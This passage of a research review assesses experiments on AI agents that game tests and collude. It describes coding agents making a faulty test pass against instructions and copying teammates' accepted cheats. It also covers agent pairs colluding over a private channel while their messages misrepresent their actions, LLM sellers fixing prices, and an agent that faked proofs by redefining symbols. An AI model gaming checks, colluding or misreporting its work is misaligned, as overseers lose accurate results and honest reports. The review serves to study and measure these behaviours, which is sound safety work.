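Short tasks allow much larger samples. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments on whether AI agents learn to cheat from one another. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Agents were instructed not to tamper with the tests or write code to fit particular test inputs, and to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

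In most conditions, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. Vaid usually planted one cheat there and changed one feature at a time. Most agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Luna.

Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. When the record showed that a teammate had cheated and the automatic check had accepted it, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record showed only honest work. Just one sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests also raised cheating among agents with an empty record. With that sentence, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents without it.

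Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. Telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Warnings from an honest teammate worked better if they came early. With a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat and 82% copied an accepted one.

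Vaid favours the explanation that acceptance acts as permission. But the record also gave agents a working method, and removing only the "accepted" and "rejected" labels reduced copying just from 81 to 74 of 84 agents. The permission and the method probably both contribute. Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84, so a study that planted only hand-written examples could have badly underestimated how much cheating spreads.

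The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, while other planted agents were honest. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the honest planted agents stayed silent, but only to 12% when they posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The evidence that cheating spreads through a network therefore comes from a single programming problem.

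Vaid reports that 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Except for the planted one, the cheating neighbours were not randomly assigned, so agents near each other may have cheated partly for shared reasons. The experiments that randomly varied the record are better evidence of causation.

Vaid's headline figure of 20,111 agents counts an agent again in each round. Counting each participant once in the two largest multi-round experiments reduces the total to about 12,400. A comparison between types of network has at most 12 independent observations, one per network, and Vaid acknowledges that it had little statistical power.

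If each agent read 50,000 tokens and wrote 5,000, the whole set would cost about $320 at Luna's reduced price. Each agent finishes a short task, and thousands of agents can work at once.

In real incidents, no experimenter controls what each agent sees. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents that shared a library of accepted mathematical proofs. One agent redefined a theorem's symbols so that the theorem became trivially true, and others found its fraudulent proofs in the library while looking for good techniques. In another case, OpenAI agents shared exploits on a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already trying to cheat, so it is unclear how much the board changed their behaviour. Vaid could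 separate the effect of exposure from agents' existing tendencies because the experimenter decided who saw what.

### Collusion against the group's own goal

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that were supposed to work as a team to schedule meetings, divide up software tasks or arrange patient transfers between hospitals. Each task had an explicit score, so the researchers could calculate how much more an agent would have earned from a different action. They then gave two of the agents a private channel and measured whether that pair gained an advantage over the others.

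The researchers tested 19 models. The private channel increased the pair's advantage in 11 of them under ordinary cooperative instructions, and in 15 when the instructions told the pair to maximise its own reward. If the channel had no effect and each model's result was as likely to rise as fall, 11 or more increases would occur about a third of the time, and 15 or more about 1% of the time. The first result is therefore weak evidence that models collude unprompted, although individual models may have shown a clear effect. Nakamura and colleagues also note that the channel gave the pair extra room to communicate as well as secrecy. A second public channel would be a useful control.

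In these experiments, what the agents wrote often didn't match what they did. Some pairs planned in writing to collude and then took ordinary actions, while others gained an advantage without saying anything suspicious. Researchers who measured only the messages would misjudge both. The main comparison used ten seeds with two runs each, most others used five seeds, and all the experiments together cost about $2,000.

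Some experiments use small samples even though more runs would cost little. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had three sellers exchange messages and set prices for ten rounds, with five runs for each of three prompts. By their definition, collusion emerged in one run with the basic prompt, in none when the prompt added advice to value long-term returns, and in three when it also gave sellers a patient, reward-seeking persona. The researchers suggest that the persona may matter. But if it had no effect, a gap as large as the one between none and three would still arise about one time in six. At 2,000 tokens per turn, a thousand runs of this game would generate 60 million tokens, which would cost $36 at DeepSeek's off-peak price.

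### A thousand conversations with one model

Even a thousand such runs would not be equivalent to a thousand runs of Q-learning, because each Q-learning run starts with a new table, while every language-model run starts from the same trained model. The language-model runs differ from one another because the program picks each token partly at random, and because early choices change what the agents read later. The agents can adapt to their history within a run, but the network's weights stay the same.

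A thousand runs of one model are therefore closer to a thousand test episodes of a frozen policy. They can measure how often that model colludes under a particular prompt, but measuring how often the same training would produce a model that colludes takes new training runs.

In Vaid's experiments, GPT-5.6 Luna nearly always cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. With 84 runs per model, the margin of error is at most about 11 percentage points, while the gap between these models is over 90. More runs of Luna would not have shown how Claude behaves. Vaid tested six commercial models, five of them from OpenAI, so they are a small, unrepresentative sample of the ways a company might train an agent.

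Studying a single model is sometimes appropriate. If thousands of firms use the same model to set prices, their customers will face collusion at the rate that model colludes under the firms' prompts.

A provider can also change the model it serves under a given name. DeepSeek (2026) announced that from 14 September it would send all requests for its V4-Pro model to V4.1-Flash. A researcher who ran half of an experiment before that date and half after would have sampled two different models. Running downloaded weights avoids this problem, which is one reason Keppo and colleagues chose an open model.

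### Borrowing the designs

Experiments on small learners are most useful here as a source of designs and hypotheses. Preregistration transfers directly. Before each experiment, Vaid fixed the sample size, main measure, analysis code and a predicted range for the result. Auditing the measure also helped. In the first experiment, only 78% of the submissions that the automatic detector flagged were cheating, and after a revision the figure rose above 99%.

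Forced deviations may be easier with language models than with neural networks that learn as they play. The researcher can copy a game's written history at round 500, change one seller's last price, and generate many continuations from there. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, a twenty-round continuation would cost about seven cents, so a hundred would cost about $7. The researcher should raise the price in half of them and lower it in the rest, because Q-learners responded to both changes in the same way.

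Re-matching sellers from different runs is a weak test when they are copies of one model, because the copies already behave alike. Pairing models from different developers is the closer equivalent. The models in Keppo and colleagues' mixed-size pair are less independent than that, because both learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1.

A seller that sees no history could replace random Q-tables as a null model for pricing. If two such sellers also charge 2.00, coordination isn't needed to explain the high price.

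The findings transfer less reliably. Adding a third seller lowered profits relative to the monopoly level among Q-learners, but among Keppo and colleagues' language models it raised the price index from 0.73 to 1.00, and adding a fourth and fifth then lowered it. Giving the future less weight reduced prices for both kinds of agent. The effect of a fixed partner appeared in only some language models. Each result from small learners can suggest a test to run on language models, but it doesn't reliably predict the outcome.

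### Screening before the expensive runs

A natural compromise is to search many conditions with agents that need little compute, then run language models only in the most interesting ones. Pierucci and colleagues propose a longer sequence of this kind. Researchers would pick a risk, write down the rules of interaction that might produce it, test those rules in a controlled environment, try remedies there, and then compare the results with data from deployed systems. There is no direct evidence yet that screening with fast learners finds the conditions in which language models fail.

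The closest evidence comes from screening one language model before testing others. Vaid ran the first 14 experiments only on Luna, a cheap model, used earlier results to choose later sample sizes, and then repeated the key conditions on other models. The effect of an accepted cheat reappeared in every other OpenAI model tested and in two small open models, but not in Claude. Luna was a poor guide to the size of the effect, since one accepted cheat led 96% of Luna agents to cheat, compared with 58% of GPT-5.6 Terra agents.

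A similar test could check whether Q-learners are useful for screening. A researcher could simulate 60 market designs with a thousand Q-learning runs each and rank them by how often collusion emerges. Language models would then play the six highest-ranked designs and six chosen at random from the other 54, with 20 runs of each. The 240 runs would cost about $800. If the random six produced as much collusion as the top six, the screening would have added nothing. With only six designs in each group, the comparison could detect only a large difference. The random group is still needed, because without it the researcher would never learn which failures the screening had missed.

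Another way to save money is to use language models for only some of the agents. In each of Vaid's large networks, 65 of the 256 agents were planted and submitted prepared code. This design works well for studying how an agent responds to its neighbours, but less well for studying spontaneous collusion, because a scripted agent can collude only if someone has written that into its script.
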